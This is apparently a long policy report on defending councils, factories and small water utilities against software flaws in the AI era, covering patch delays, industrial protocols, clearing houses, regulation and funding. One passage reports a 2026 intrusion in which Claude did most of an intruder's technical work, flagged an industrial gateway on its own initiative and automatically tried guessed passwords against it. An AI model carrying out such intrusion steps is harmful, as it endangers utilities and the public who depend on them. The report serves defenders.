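The planning system is the hardest part of the second task because architects need to submit drawings and residents have a right to see applications. The staff could put the submission page behind a separate login service and copy public documents every night to a plain website with no connection back to the planning system. An attacker who broke into that website would find only documents that anyone can read. The staff should also separate the planning system from the rest of the council's network, so that an attacker who gets into it can't reach payroll or social care records.

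For the rehearsal, planning officers should spend a morning working from paper and the nightly copies, and write down what they couldn't do. The backup needs to be stored where an attacker with an administrator's password can't delete it. If restoring the system takes four days, the council needs a way to handle four days of urgent applications, regardless of how its IT staff handle updates.

The case for replacing the old system comes last because it doesn't make anything safer this quarter, but its deadline is the only one staff can't move. If the council settles its budget in eight weeks, staff should write the case first. It should give the supplier's record on past fixes, the date support ends and the yearly cost of keeping the old system, so that councillors can compare the cost of replacing it with the cost of waiting.

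An AI model can help with some of this, for example by comparing the firewall's settings with the list of permitted systems or turning old notes into recovery instructions. Staff should remove passwords and residents' data from anything they upload. Scanning the council's few in-house scripts can wait until the other tasks are finished.

A hospital would start with the rehearsal, since it can't send patients away while it restores a server. If manufacturers forbid changes to the software on its scanners or laboratory machines, it would put those machines on a separate network. A small school without its own IT staff can ask its local authority or IT contractor for the evidence in the table. It can do disruptive work in the holidays, but urgent fixes shouldn't wait until then. Publicly owned water utilities can follow the same order for their office computers, but not for their pumps.

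After the first quarter, a manager can check progress each month with four numbers: the number of internet-facing systems with no named owner, the age of the oldest missing update, the days since the last successful restore, and the number of unsupported systems with no funded replacement. None of these should improve just because somebody stopped counting a system. A falling number of alerts is a poor measure, because alerts also stop when a scan breaks.

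Someone other than the two IT staff should confirm the numbers. British departments used to assess their own security, and the National Audit Office found that this gave the government a poor picture of how secure they were. A council can't afford a full outside review every quarter, but it could swap half a day of staff time with a neighbouring council. The visitor would try to open the planning system from outside, choose one backup for the staff to restore, and ask to see the budget line for the replacement.

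## How industrial operators can defend equipment they cannot patch quickly

The factory in the earlier example needed 120 days to install a fix and spent 90 of them waiting for a planned stop in production. More IT staff wouldn't have shortened that wait, because the delay comes from the equipment and how plants use it.

### Why plants patch slowly

Programmable logic controllers run much of the world's industrial equipment. They are small, rugged computers that read sensors and switch pumps, valves and motors. While offices replace laptops every few years, a plant may keep a controller for twenty years or more because it came with a machine that still works. The OT security company Dragos points out that flaws in industrial software therefore matter for longer.

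Updating a controller usually means stopping the equipment it runs. A glass furnace can burn for years without a break, and a water company has to keep pressure in its pipes. Engineers therefore save updates for planned shutdowns, when they also have to inspect and repair the machinery.

Some controllers exist to prevent accidents, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. An outside body may have certified such a controller's exact combination of hardware and software, so changing the software can mean repeating the tests. An operator may also lose its support contract if it installs an update before the machine's supplier has approved it.

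Many industrial protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages, were not designed to keep out attackers. Modbus dates from 1979, and its basic form has no passwords or signatures. A controller that uses it will carry out a valid command from any computer that can reach it. An attacker on the same network may not need a software flaw, so operators have to restrict who can reach their machines even when the plant is fully patched.

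### When finding more flaws raises the risk

In early September 2026, CISA released ten advisories on industrial products together, eight of them new. They covered equipment, such as a Rockwell communications module, and software, such as a remote-access program for machines. An operator has to work out which of these products it owns, then wait for a shutdown to update most of them.

Suppose the factory stops every six months, and its engineers can test and install ten updates each time. If suppliers disclose six relevant flaws between stops, each with its own update, the engineers can fix them all. If AI-assisted research raises that number to 30, then 20 remain unpatched after the first stop and 40 after the second. The engineers fix more flaws than before, but attackers can read about dozens that are still open. Suppliers can help by bundling several fixes into one update, though the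 engineers still have to test it.

Operators sometimes cannot patch a flaw because no fix has been released. Viakoo's *Daily OT Security News* (2026) reports on a summer advisory about flaws that could crash devices using lib60870, a library for a protocol common in energy and water. The library's maker recommended updating to a new version "when it is available".

Defenders still need to look for flaws, but finding one protects a plant sooner if the supplier also publishes a workaround that operators can apply without a shutdown, such as blocking a specific network connection.

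### What AI changes for an attacker

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, covers 226 sources on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. It concludes that some AI-assisted attack techniques from office IT may also work on industrial networks. A successful attack still requires knowledge of the protocol, the physical process, its safety limits and the particular site, though AI makes that knowledge easier to acquire. The evidence was strongest for AI that assists a human attacker and weaker for AI that breaks into infrastructure on its own.

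Site knowledge matters because a controller stores its readings and settings in numbered slots. An intruder might see that slot 17 contains the number 62 without knowing whether that is a tank level, a temperature or a pump speed. An engineering drawing may show which it is, and an AI model could interpret the drawing if the intruder found it on the office network. Plants should therefore protect those drawings as carefully as their passwords.

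An attacker needs less of this knowledge to stop operations than to cause precise damage. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing water for about four hours. Nobody was hurt. An attack can also stop production without reaching a controller. Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, halted production for about five weeks from September 2025 after an attack on its IT systems. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI in either case.

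#### Tests on simulated plants

The survey's literature search ended in January 2026, four months before Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported further research suggesting that AI is improving at attacking industrial systems.

These results weaken the idea that industrial systems are too specialised for AI to attack, but we can infer less from them about how often an attack on a real plant would succeed. A simulation has to contain all the information needed to solve it, whereas at a real plant some of what an attacker needs to know may exist only on paper or in an operator's memory. Operators might also notice a pump behaving strangely and take over by hand.

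#### Two attacks in which AI played a part

The best-documented case is an intrusion at a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Gambit Security recovered the intruder's files, and Dragos analysed more than 350 of them. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude to do most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to process the stolen data.

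While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a gateway that passes data between office computers and industrial equipment. The intruder had shown no interest in such equipment, but Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into the industrial systems.

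Dragos concludes that AI made the industrial systems easier for the intruder to notice but gave the intruder no new way to attack them. It argues that operators need to monitor their industrial networks as well as block intruders. Dragos sells such monitoring, but its argument is reasonable here because a long run of failed logins is easy to spot if somebody is watching.

In August, the NSA, the FBI and other American agencies warned of an "active threat" to Siemens controllers in the United States. Attackers were searching for controllers connected to the internet and preparing AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools, according to *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). The agencies warned that exploitation could disrupt industrial processes or damage equipment.

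Later that month, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) covered a wave of attacks under a headline saying that AI was "supercharging" hacks of utilities. These two cases support the narrower claim that AI did much of the work in one intrusion and wrote tools for another campaign. Neither shows that AI caused physical damage.

### From Claude's finding to the factory floor

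OPC UA is a protocol that lets machines from different manufacturers exchange readings and commands. Manufacturers can build it into their products with open62541, an open-source library. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in that library by reading its code.

The flaw was an integer overflow, which happens when a result is too large for the space a program has reserved for it. Similarly, a four-digit counter can't show 200 × 50 = 10,000, so it shows 0000. When open62541 multiplied the dimensions of a table to work out its size, very large dimensions could produce an answer that was too small. The library might then write data outside the memory set aside for the table. A remote attacker may be able to trigger this, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65423* (2026), which rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. A second CVE record covers reading outside that memory.

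| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 March | Anthropic logged the finding |
| 9 April | Trail of Bits, a security firm, reported it to the maintainers |
| 9 May | The maintainers acknowledged the report |
| 27 July | The maintainers released fixed versions |
| 30 July | CISA published an advisory |
| 17 September | Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its task to ship the fix |

Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PJV7Z0AR · open62541* (2026) and Agarwal's *o6 Automation open62541* (2026). Anthropic dates the patch to 22 July. Agarwal, who found two other flaws fixed in the same releases, gives 27 July and could not find the fixes in the versions just before. A plant should therefore check for version 1.3.19, 1.4.18, 1.5.6 or later rather than rely on a date.

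CISA credited two other researchers with this flaw, which suggests that Claude was not alone in finding it.

Red Hat's *Bug 2509793* (2026) shows that Fedora's packagers took about seven weeks to act on the advisory, and a factory has more to do. It first has to find out that it uses the library, which may be hidden inside a machine bought years ago. The machine's supplier then has to check its own copy of the library, because the build settings it chose determine which flaws apply. Agarwal notified several suppliers that were shipping affected versions, and they were still working on fixes at the end of July.

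If the supplier took 30 days after the advisory, as in the earlier example, and the factory then waited 90 days for a shutdown, the fix would reach the machine on 27 November, 232 days after the maintainers received the report. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean the fix has been widely installed. It would therefore have counted this flaw as patched for four months while the factory's machine was still vulnerable.

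### A procedure for a plant or utility

Since the factory can't install the fix before the shutdown, it has to make the flaw harder to reach and prepare for an attack that succeeds anyway. The county water utility with two IT staff can follow the same steps if its pump operators take part.

#### List the equipment

Someone should walk around the site with an operator and record each controller's model, software version, network connections and supplier, and what would happen if it stopped. An automatic scan can miss equipment that is switched off, and some old controllers crash when a scanner sends them unexpected messages. It is safer to start by examining a copy of the network traffic.

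The utility should also ask each supplier which libraries its products contain. Without that list, the utility can't tell whether an advisory about open62541 affects its equipment.

An AI model can turn the notes into a searchable list, but staff should use an approved tool. Thapa and colleagues warn that employees may expose sensitive operational details by putting them into public chatbots. For example, a diagram of the route from the office network to the pumps would be very useful to an attacker.

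#### Take controllers off the internet

The August campaign searched for controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. An outside scan of the utility's own internet addresses will find many of them, but staff should also check for mobile modems that a supplier installed years ago, because these may use other addresses.

In February, CISA's *ICSA-26-036-03* (2026) recommended minimising network exposure in response to an earlier open62541 flaw. Unlike patching, this measure also left operators that followed the advice better protected in July against flaws they hadn't heard of in February.

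#### Separate the plant from the office

The office needs some information from the plant, but it rarely needs to send commands. For instance, the utility's billing department may need to know how much water the pumps delivered. The pumps can send those figures to a server in a separate zone between the plant and office networks, and the billing department can read them there. A firewall should block all other traffic unless someone has written down why it is necessary.

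The two networks should also have separate accounts and passwords. Otherwise an intruder who steals an administrator's office password may be able to use it in the plant. Operators can test the separation by trying to open a controller's settings page from an ordinary office computer.

#### Control remote access

Suppliers often connect remotely to diagnose faults, which saves a small utility from waiting days for a visit. They should all connect through one entry point with two-factor login. The operator should open each connection for a specific job, monitor it if possible and close it afterwards.

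The entry point will have flaws too, as the September advisory on remote-connection software showed. But the utility can usually update it without stopping the pumps, so it should install fixes there within days, even if the controllers have to wait until spring.

#### Watch for unusual traffic

Industrial networks are often easier to monitor than office networks because the same machines exchange similar messages all day. A new computer sending commands to a pump should stand out. Monitoring also has to cover traffic between machines inside the plant, since a sensor at the network boundary won't detect an intruder who has already passed it.

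Somebody has to receive the alerts at night. If the utility can't staff this, it could send the most serious alerts to the operator on duty, with written instructions on which cable to disconnect and whom to call. AI can help sort alerts, but Thapa and colleagues stress that infrastructure operators can tolerate few false alarms and need human checks. An AI system that disconnects a pump because of a false alarm could itself cause an outage.

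#### Protect what has to wait

For each flaw that has to wait for the shutdown, the engineers should choose a temporary measure, such as blocking one type of connection, turning off an unused feature or setting a controller's physical key switch so that nobody can change its program remotely. One of the flaws Agarwal found in open62541 affects only products that use a particular encrypted messaging feature, which is off by default. A plant can ask its supplier whether its products use the feature and, if they don't, spend its limited shutdown time on another flaw.

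People tend to remove temporary measures when they need a connection in a hurry. The list of these measures should name the person responsible for each one and the shutdown after which it will no longer be needed, and someone should test each measure every month.

#### Practise running by hand

A water utility should run one pumping station for a full shift without its control computers. Operators would read gauges, open valves and take water samples themselves. If this takes four people and the utility has only two on duty, it learns before an emergency that it would need help from a neighbouring utility.

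Staff also need offline copies of the controllers' programs and a printed list of normal settings. Once a year, they should load one of these copies onto a spare controller, because an untested backup may be for an older machine.

### Stopping now or isolating the equipment

Suppose the factory's supplier releases an update for a serious flaw 90 days before the next planned shutdown. The factory can stop production now to install it, isolate the equipment until the shutdown, or carry on as before. If it isolates the equipment, staff have to carry production orders to the line on checked storage devices, and suppliers have to visit in person. All the costs and probabilities below are assumptions.

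| | Stop now | Isolate for 90 days | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost production | 2 days × $150,000 = $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Extra work | $40,000 | 90 × $1,000 = $90,000 | $0 |
| Risk that the rushed update fails | 10% × $300,000 = $30,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Risk of an attack costing $5 million | $0 | 1% × $5 million = $50,000 | 8% × $5 million = $400,000 |
| **Expected cost** | **$370,000** | **$140,000** | **$400,000** |

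Isolation is much cheaper than stopping here. Stopping would become the better option only if the chance of an attack despite isolation exceeded 5.6%, well above the assumed 1%.

The length of the wait matters more. Each day of isolation costs $1,000 in extra work and about $560 in remaining risk, so after roughly 240 days isolation costs more than stopping. If the next shutdown were a year away, the factory should stop sooner, perhaps on a holiday weekend when it would lose less production.

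The calculation also assumes that isolation works. Disconnecting the line from the office may achieve little if the line can't run without the vulnerable connection, or if there are signs that an intruder is already inside. If the supplier hasn't released an update, stopping production for two days protects the factory only during those two days.

Industrial operators shouldn't use a table of costs to decide whether to risk people's lives. If an attack could release a toxic gas and the engineers can't confirm that the safety system is separate, they should stop the process. At the water utility, stopping the pumps could itself endanger people, so the utility would have to isolate them and run them by hand if necessary. It can do that only if its staff have practised.

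### Whom Anthropic's programme reaches

Industrial suppliers complained about being left out of the first round of Project Glasswing, as Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) described in May. Many of the partners that joined in June were vendors whose code runs in critical infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. The OT security companies Dragos and Nozomi Networks have also joined.

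On 8 October, Anthropic went further with its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It provides frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect industrial sites, so they can find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, lists 11 founding partners:

- **Consultancies:** Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PwC
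- **General security companies:** CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- **OT security specialists:** Dragos, Insane Cyber and Nozomi Networks
- **Equipment makers:** Hitachi and Rockwell Automation

Working through these companies makes sense because their engineers already have access to customers' sites and know which controllers crash during a scan and which changes need a shutdown. An operator that used the model without their help would have to learn much of this by trial and error.

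Equipment makers may be the most valuable partners. If Rockwell repairs a controller's software, every customer that uses the controller can eventually install the fix, including those that have never hired a security consultant. A consultancy mostly helps the operators that pay it, and while it can isolate a controller, it usually can't repair the software inside.

Anthropic's programme to secure critical infrastructure doesn't make shutdowns more frequent. Sabin notes that it is unclear how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, and that Anthropic didn't specify who would pay for the computing. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that Glasswing's many findings have not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It also says infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure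 critical infrastructure*). The company describes the first partners as a small group for learning what works, so it would be unfair to expect national coverage yet.

#### What small water utilities still lack

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If each of the 11 partners helped 100 of them, which is probably generous, the programme would reach about 2%. Those would most likely be larger utilities that can afford such companies. A utility with two IT staff and no security contract has no obvious way to get help through the programme.

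An industrial operator can apply directly for the lowest of the three access tiers in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and for subsidised AI use. Anthropic's credit scheme for local governments reserves places for larger local bodies that support critical infrastructure, according to Hoodline's *Claude cash blitz* (2026). A privately owned water company or a residents' cooperative probably wouldn't qualify for that scheme, although its pumps may be just as exposed.

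Most of the procedure above doesn't involve reading code, so credits would pay for little of it. Somebody has to find the forgotten modem, install a firewall and stand beside the operators while they run a pump by hand. A small public utility also has to fit this work into a fixed local budget. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) call for federally supported, hands-on help for smaller systems. That would meet the county utility's needs much better than another scanning tool.

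In a one-week visit, an engineer who knows industrial equipment could probably list the controllers, take them off the internet and put the supplier's connection behind a two-factor login. The utility's own staff could then use an AI model to check the firewall's settings and keep the list up to date. If the utility can get only one kind of help, it should ask for the engineer's visit.

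## Choosing support that several kinds of organisation can share

Councils, factories, small software companies and volunteer maintainers depend on many of the same software libraries and lack many of the same skills, so a well-chosen grant or public service can help several of them. AI access is easy to give away, but recipients are often short of other things.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

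Dave Chismon's *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, 2026) starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker mostly needs to know whether an exploit works. AI agents are good at this kind of task because they can try something, see whether it worked and try again.

Defenders rarely get such a clear answer, and they work on the live systems they are trying to protect. An attacker may lose a few minutes on a failed exploit, but a bad patch can take down a company's remote access, and a bad firewall rule can stop part of its business. Chismon therefore thinks a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Martin reports that Chismon also said some boards would be about as unhappy with a defensive mistake that shut down their IT as with an attack.

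Much of the delay in the earlier examples is political in this sense. A plant manager has to agree to a shutdown, and councillors have to budget for a new planning system. An AI model can't make either decision. If a funder gives the council only a scanner, the council learns about more flaws but takes just as long to remove them.

But AI can also make fixes easier to test and install. Much of that work is technical, such as rebuilding a product and checking that its old features still work, and automated tests give AI agents the clear results they need. If the council's supplier used AI to cut testing and packaging from 45 days to 25, the council would be exposed for 34 days instead of 54.

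Chainguard, a company that rebuilds open-source packages with fixes included, provides some evidence for this. Its *Summer of Clearinghouses* reports that the company fixes most published flaws in about two days, usually with no human involvement. That figure is Chainguard's own and covers preparing the packages, which customers still have to install.

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for analysts. The NCSC suggests judging each use by its reach, impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and how easily the result can be reversed. Testing an update on a copy of the planning system does well on all five criteria, while letting an agent install updates on a water utility's pump controllers does badly on most.

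A British government trial suggests that scanning code no longer needs a large budget. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff from nine public organisations used frontier models to scan government code that was already public. In a month they identified 407 weaknesses and fixed all the critical ones. They spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. The centre warns that agents produce findings far faster than people can check them. It also found that many models performed about equally well when people designed the tasks carefully, so a funder needn't insist on the most restricted model.

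### Five kinds of shared help

| Kind of help | Step it speeds up most | Who usually pays | Who often misses out | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing houses | Sorting reports and preparing fixes | Members, customers and sponsors | Organisations that only buy finished products | Operators' own counts |
| Vetted providers | Checking findings and isolating systems | Clients or grant-makers | Organisations with no security contract | Few public results |
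| National services | Noticing flaws and chasing fixes | Taxpayers | Depends on the service | Government figures with no comparison group |
| Clinics and volunteers | Basic protection and planning | Universities, donors and the volunteers themselves | Organisations that need help at night or for years | Mostly counts of clients |
| Insurance | Recovery after an attack | Policyholders | Organisations that can't meet insurers' conditions | Fewer claims from certified firms, for unclear reasons |

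#### Clearing houses

A clearing house collects vulnerability reports from many organisations, removes duplicates and coordinates the fixes. Several companies announced one in the summer of 2026. Firms that used AI to test their own applications kept finding flaws in open-source libraries and needed somewhere to send working exploits for code they couldn't repair themselves.

Chainguard's coalition is called Athena. Members submit findings through an encrypted portal, and Chainguard traces when each flaw entered the code and checks whether the newest version has already fixed it. It then rebuilds the affected libraries and gives members the repaired versions for 30 days before disclosure. Athena launched with more than two dozen members, including Cisco and JPMorganChase. By then it had processed over 20,000 findings and shipped 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to Help Net Security's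 *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches*. One patch can deal with several findings, so these figures don't show what share of the flaws Athena fixed.

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell a similar service called Lightwell. When IBM (2026) launched it commercially in July, its ordinary tier offered more than 6,500 repaired package versions. Lightwell adds each fix to the version a customer already runs, which is called backporting. A full upgrade might change dozens of features that the customer then has to test. A backport should change very little, which could save a SaaS vendor or a factory's software supplier a lot of work.

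Lightwell also has a premium tier in which members share undisclosed flaws and fixes under embargo. It opened only to financial firms, though IBM plans to add government, healthcare and telecommunications. In August, IBM (2026) offered Lightwell free to more than 185 American research universities and 100 large charities and think tanks, but not to councils, small water utilities or software companies. IBM says companies have been able to buy the ordinary tier through Amazon's cloud marketplace since 1 December. This may simplify purchasing for a SaaS vendor that already runs its product on Amazon's cloud.

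The Linux Foundation (2026) launched a nonprofit alternative, Akrites, in June with support from Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Organisations can join by contributing engineers or money to securing critical open-source software. Akrites sends its fixes back to the original projects, so people who never joined can use them too. It also plans to look after critical packages that have no active maintainer. But Linux distributions already share undisclosed flaws on a private mailing list, and if the two groups don't cooperate, maintainers could have to deal with both.

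A council would gain little by joining any of these, because it relies on its supplier to put a repaired library into the software it bought. If the supplier got the fix 30 days before disclosure, it could do 30 of its 45 days of work in advance, which would cut the council's exposure from 54 days to 24. A funder that wants to help councils should therefore consider paying for their suppliers' memberships. The supplier would have to hold back its update until the embargo ended, because releasing it early could reveal the flaw to attackers.

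An embargo is less help to organisations outside it, because they get no early fix and attackers can start studying the published fix as soon as the embargo ends. In its own experiments, Chainguard has turned an advisory into a working exploit in under an hour.

A collection of undisclosed exploits is also an attractive target for thieves. Chainguard argues that there should be a few large clearing houses, because small ones couldn't afford to protect such a collection and dozens would get in one another's way. Chainguard runs one of the large ones, so it benefits from this conclusion. Its stronger argument is that a clearing house that releases fixes quickly has fewer unfixed flaws to steal.

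The American government has its own clearing house, Gold Eagle. It mainly coordinates work and doesn't order companies to fix flaws, and the administration hadn't said at its July launch which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. For a council with two IT staff and twelve open flaws, a reliable list of the two or three flaws that matter most would be more useful than another scanner.

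#### Providers that use AI for their clients

An organisation without security staff can hire a company that already has access to a frontier model and knows how to use it. The provider sets up the login controls, checks the findings and gives the client a short list of things to do. In the British trial, one department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Claude. A provider could develop such instructions once and use them for fifty clients.

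The client or a grant has to pay for this, and few providers have published results that would let a buyer compare them. A funder could pay for completed work, such as making a system unreachable by outsiders, because paying for each finding would reward providers for producing longer lists of findings.

An attack on a shared provider can also spread to its clients. In July 2021, criminals exploited flaws in Kaseya's remote-management software, which many IT companies use to look after their clients' computers. By Kaseya's estimate, they reached up to 1,500 businesses through a few dozen of those companies. A funder should require separate credentials for each client, so that a stolen password opens only one network.

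#### National services and Cyber Shield

Governments can provide some help to thousands of organisations at little extra cost for each one. In Britain, the NCSC offers free services through its Active Cyber Defence programme, and was exploring a second phase of it in 2025, according to RUSI. The programme's Early Warning service alerts organisations when the agency's data suggest that malware is active on their network or that they have exposed a vulnerable service. SaaS vendors, charities and councils can all sign up. Services like this help organisations notice problems sooner, but someone at the organisation still has to deal with them.

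Cyber Shield, which the NCSC is still building, is more ambitious. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against them, in some cases without human intervention.

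In his post, Chismon calls safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem, and the agency intends to publish a research agenda for it. He tells organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way in the meantime. The plan also centres on government and critical infrastructure, so most SaaS vendors and maintainers would benefit only indirectly. A council shouldn't postpone replacing its planning system in the hope that Cyber Shield will protect it.

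The British government has had more results from simpler work. Two pilots, including the code-scanning trial, had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses by October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and the government is now extending the programme. In another small test, AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in its own cloud settings (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). Checking cloud settings may suit small organisations better than scanning code, because they can usually correct a bad setting without waiting for a supplier.

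#### Clinics and volunteers

Supervised students at university cybersecurity clinics give free help to charities, small businesses and local governments. Many American clinics belong to the Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics. The DEF CON Franklin project matches volunteers from the hacking community with small water utilities.

Clinics are good for work with a clear end, such as listing internet-facing systems, turning on two-factor login or running a recovery exercise. They are less suitable for installing urgent fixes, because students have exams and leave at the end of term. A clinic that cost $200,000 a year and helped 20 organisations would spend $10,000 on each, which is much cheaper than hiring staff, provided the improvements last. The clinic should phone each client six months later to find out which recommendations the client carried out, since counting clients or student hours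 wouldn't show this.

Volunteers also need supervision and written limits on what they may touch. For a water utility, it is safest if they start with the office network and leave the pump controllers to someone who knows that equipment.

#### Insurance

Cyber insurance can pay for investigators, lawyers and lost income after an attack, which could keep a 60-person company from closing. Insurers can also require two-factor login or tested backups before they sell a policy. But insurance can't recover stolen records or speed up a supplier's fix.

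The most encouraging figure is for Cyber Essentials, a British certification scheme for basic controls such as firewalls and prompt updates. The NCSC (2024) reported that certified businesses were 92% less likely than uncertified ones to claim on their cyber insurance. The controls probably help, but firms that seek certification may have been more careful to begin with, so a funder shouldn't expect paying for certificates to produce a 92% drop in claims.

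AI also makes the risk harder to insure. House fires are mostly independent, but one flaw in a widely used software library could lead to thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers may respond by raising premiums or excluding such events, and organisations that are slow to patch would probably be affected first.

### Giving defenders a head start

The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a voluntary way to give defenders early access to models. Developers could let the American government use a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

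It doesn't say how long the partners' own head start should last. If a developer keeps its public release date and the government takes the first 30 days, companies that maintain important software have 30 fewer days to search it for vulnerabilities.

Companies that supply many slow organisations, including makers of planning systems, hospital software and factory controllers, could use a month of early access better than their customers could. A rural hospital, for example, would gain little from it because it can't change the code in its equipment. In return for access, the suppliers could agree to release fixes for supported versions and publish a temporary measure for customers who have to wait.

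Advance notice can also help without anyone sharing a model. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, announces the date of an important security release some days ahead without describing the flaw, so attackers learn that a fix is coming but not where to look. A council with two IT staff could then make sure one of them is working that day. Suppliers of industrial equipment could do the same weeks ahead, so that plants have time to prepare a shutdown or arrange to isolate their machines.

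### Laws that make suppliers do more of the work

Grants pay for repairs after a supplier has sold insecure software. The law can require the supplier to pay for them instead.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | What it requires | Does it reach SaaS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices must report attacked flaws and provide security updates | Only if the online service is part of a product, such as a phone app |
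| EU NIS2 Directive | National rules due by 17 October 2024, which several countries missed | Organisations in listed sectors must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and report serious incidents | Usually, if the company has at least 50 staff |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still a bill in October 2026 | Would extend existing rules to larger IT service providers, data centres and critical suppliers | The existing 2018 rules already cover many cloud services, except those of small companies |

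#### The Cyber Resilience Act

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product, the Act gives it 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

From December 2027, manufacturers of new products will have to provide free security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will also have to tell the component's maintainers and, where appropriate, share any fix it has written. The two volunteers could then receive patches from companies that used to repair their own copies without telling them. They could also receive thirty different patches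 for the same flaw, which a clearing house could combine into one.

Volunteers who publish code without making a business of it fall outside the Act. Foundations and companies that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use count as "stewards", with lighter duties. They must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting requirements, but they can't be fined under the Act. This division is sensible because heavier duties might lead foundations to stop supporting small projects.

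The main update duties don't cover products sold before December 2027 unless the manufacturer later makes a substantial change. They therefore don't require updates for the council's nine-year-old planning system or the factory's old controllers. The law will mostly help the council and the factory with what they buy next. Until December 2027, buyers can write a support period into their contracts.

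If the expense-claims company sells only a service that people use in a browser, the Act probably doesn't apply to it. If it also provides a phone app that photographs receipts, the app is a product, and the Act covers the parts of the company's servers that the app needs to work.

#### NIS2 and the British bill

NIS2 applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health and cloud services. Most SaaS counts as cloud computing under the directive, so a 60-person vendor that sells in the EU is probably in scope. After a significant incident, the vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Each country decides whether to include local government, so a German council and a Spanish one may have different duties.

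Organisations covered by NIS2 also have to consider their suppliers' security, which gives a water company a reason to ask its software supplier how fast it releases fixes. A small utility may have too little bargaining power to get a useful answer, so it would do better to negotiate with twenty others.

The British bill would cover medium-sized and large companies that manage other organisations' IT, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. As introduced, it doesn't cover councils themselves. The government is considering whether the new rules should also cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses.

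None of these laws funds the work it requires, so suppliers may raise prices, drop old products early or stop selling to small customers. A government that tightens the rules should monitor prices and support periods, and perhaps help small buyers cover any price increases.

### Dividing $1 million

Suppose a regional funder has $1 million to spend on 100 councils over one year. Each council has an old, internet-facing planning system, and 25 of these systems no longer get updates. The funder wants to prevent as many exposed days as it can, where an exposed day is one flaw left open at one council for one day. A flaw left open for ten days at three councils therefore counts as 30 exposed days.

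The funder makes these assumptions:

- **Flaws:** One serious flaw a month becomes public in each system, and attackers start using it after five days.
- **Supported systems:** Each flaw leaves a council exposed for 54 days, as in the earlier example.
- **Unsupported systems:** Every flaw stays open until the end of the year. With twelve 30-day months, this comes to 2,280 exposed days per system.
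- **Isolation:** It costs $20,000 per system and prevents 90% of the exposed days.
- **Shared patching team:** An engineer costs $100,000, serves 25 councils and cuts their installation time from 14 days to two.
- **Paid maintainers:** A developer costs $100,000. Twice a year, a flaw in a library becomes public before there is a fix, and the developer releases the fix 30 days sooner. Fifty of the councils use the library.
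- **Scanning credits:** The councils have no source code for the planning systems and no spare hours, so scans lead to no extra fixes.

| What $100,000 buys | Calculation | Exposed days avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of five unsupported systems | 5 × 2,280 × 90% | 10,260 |
| One engineer on the patching team | 25 councils × 12 flaws × 12 days | 3,600 |
| One paid maintainer | 2 flaws × 30 days × 50 councils | 3,000 |
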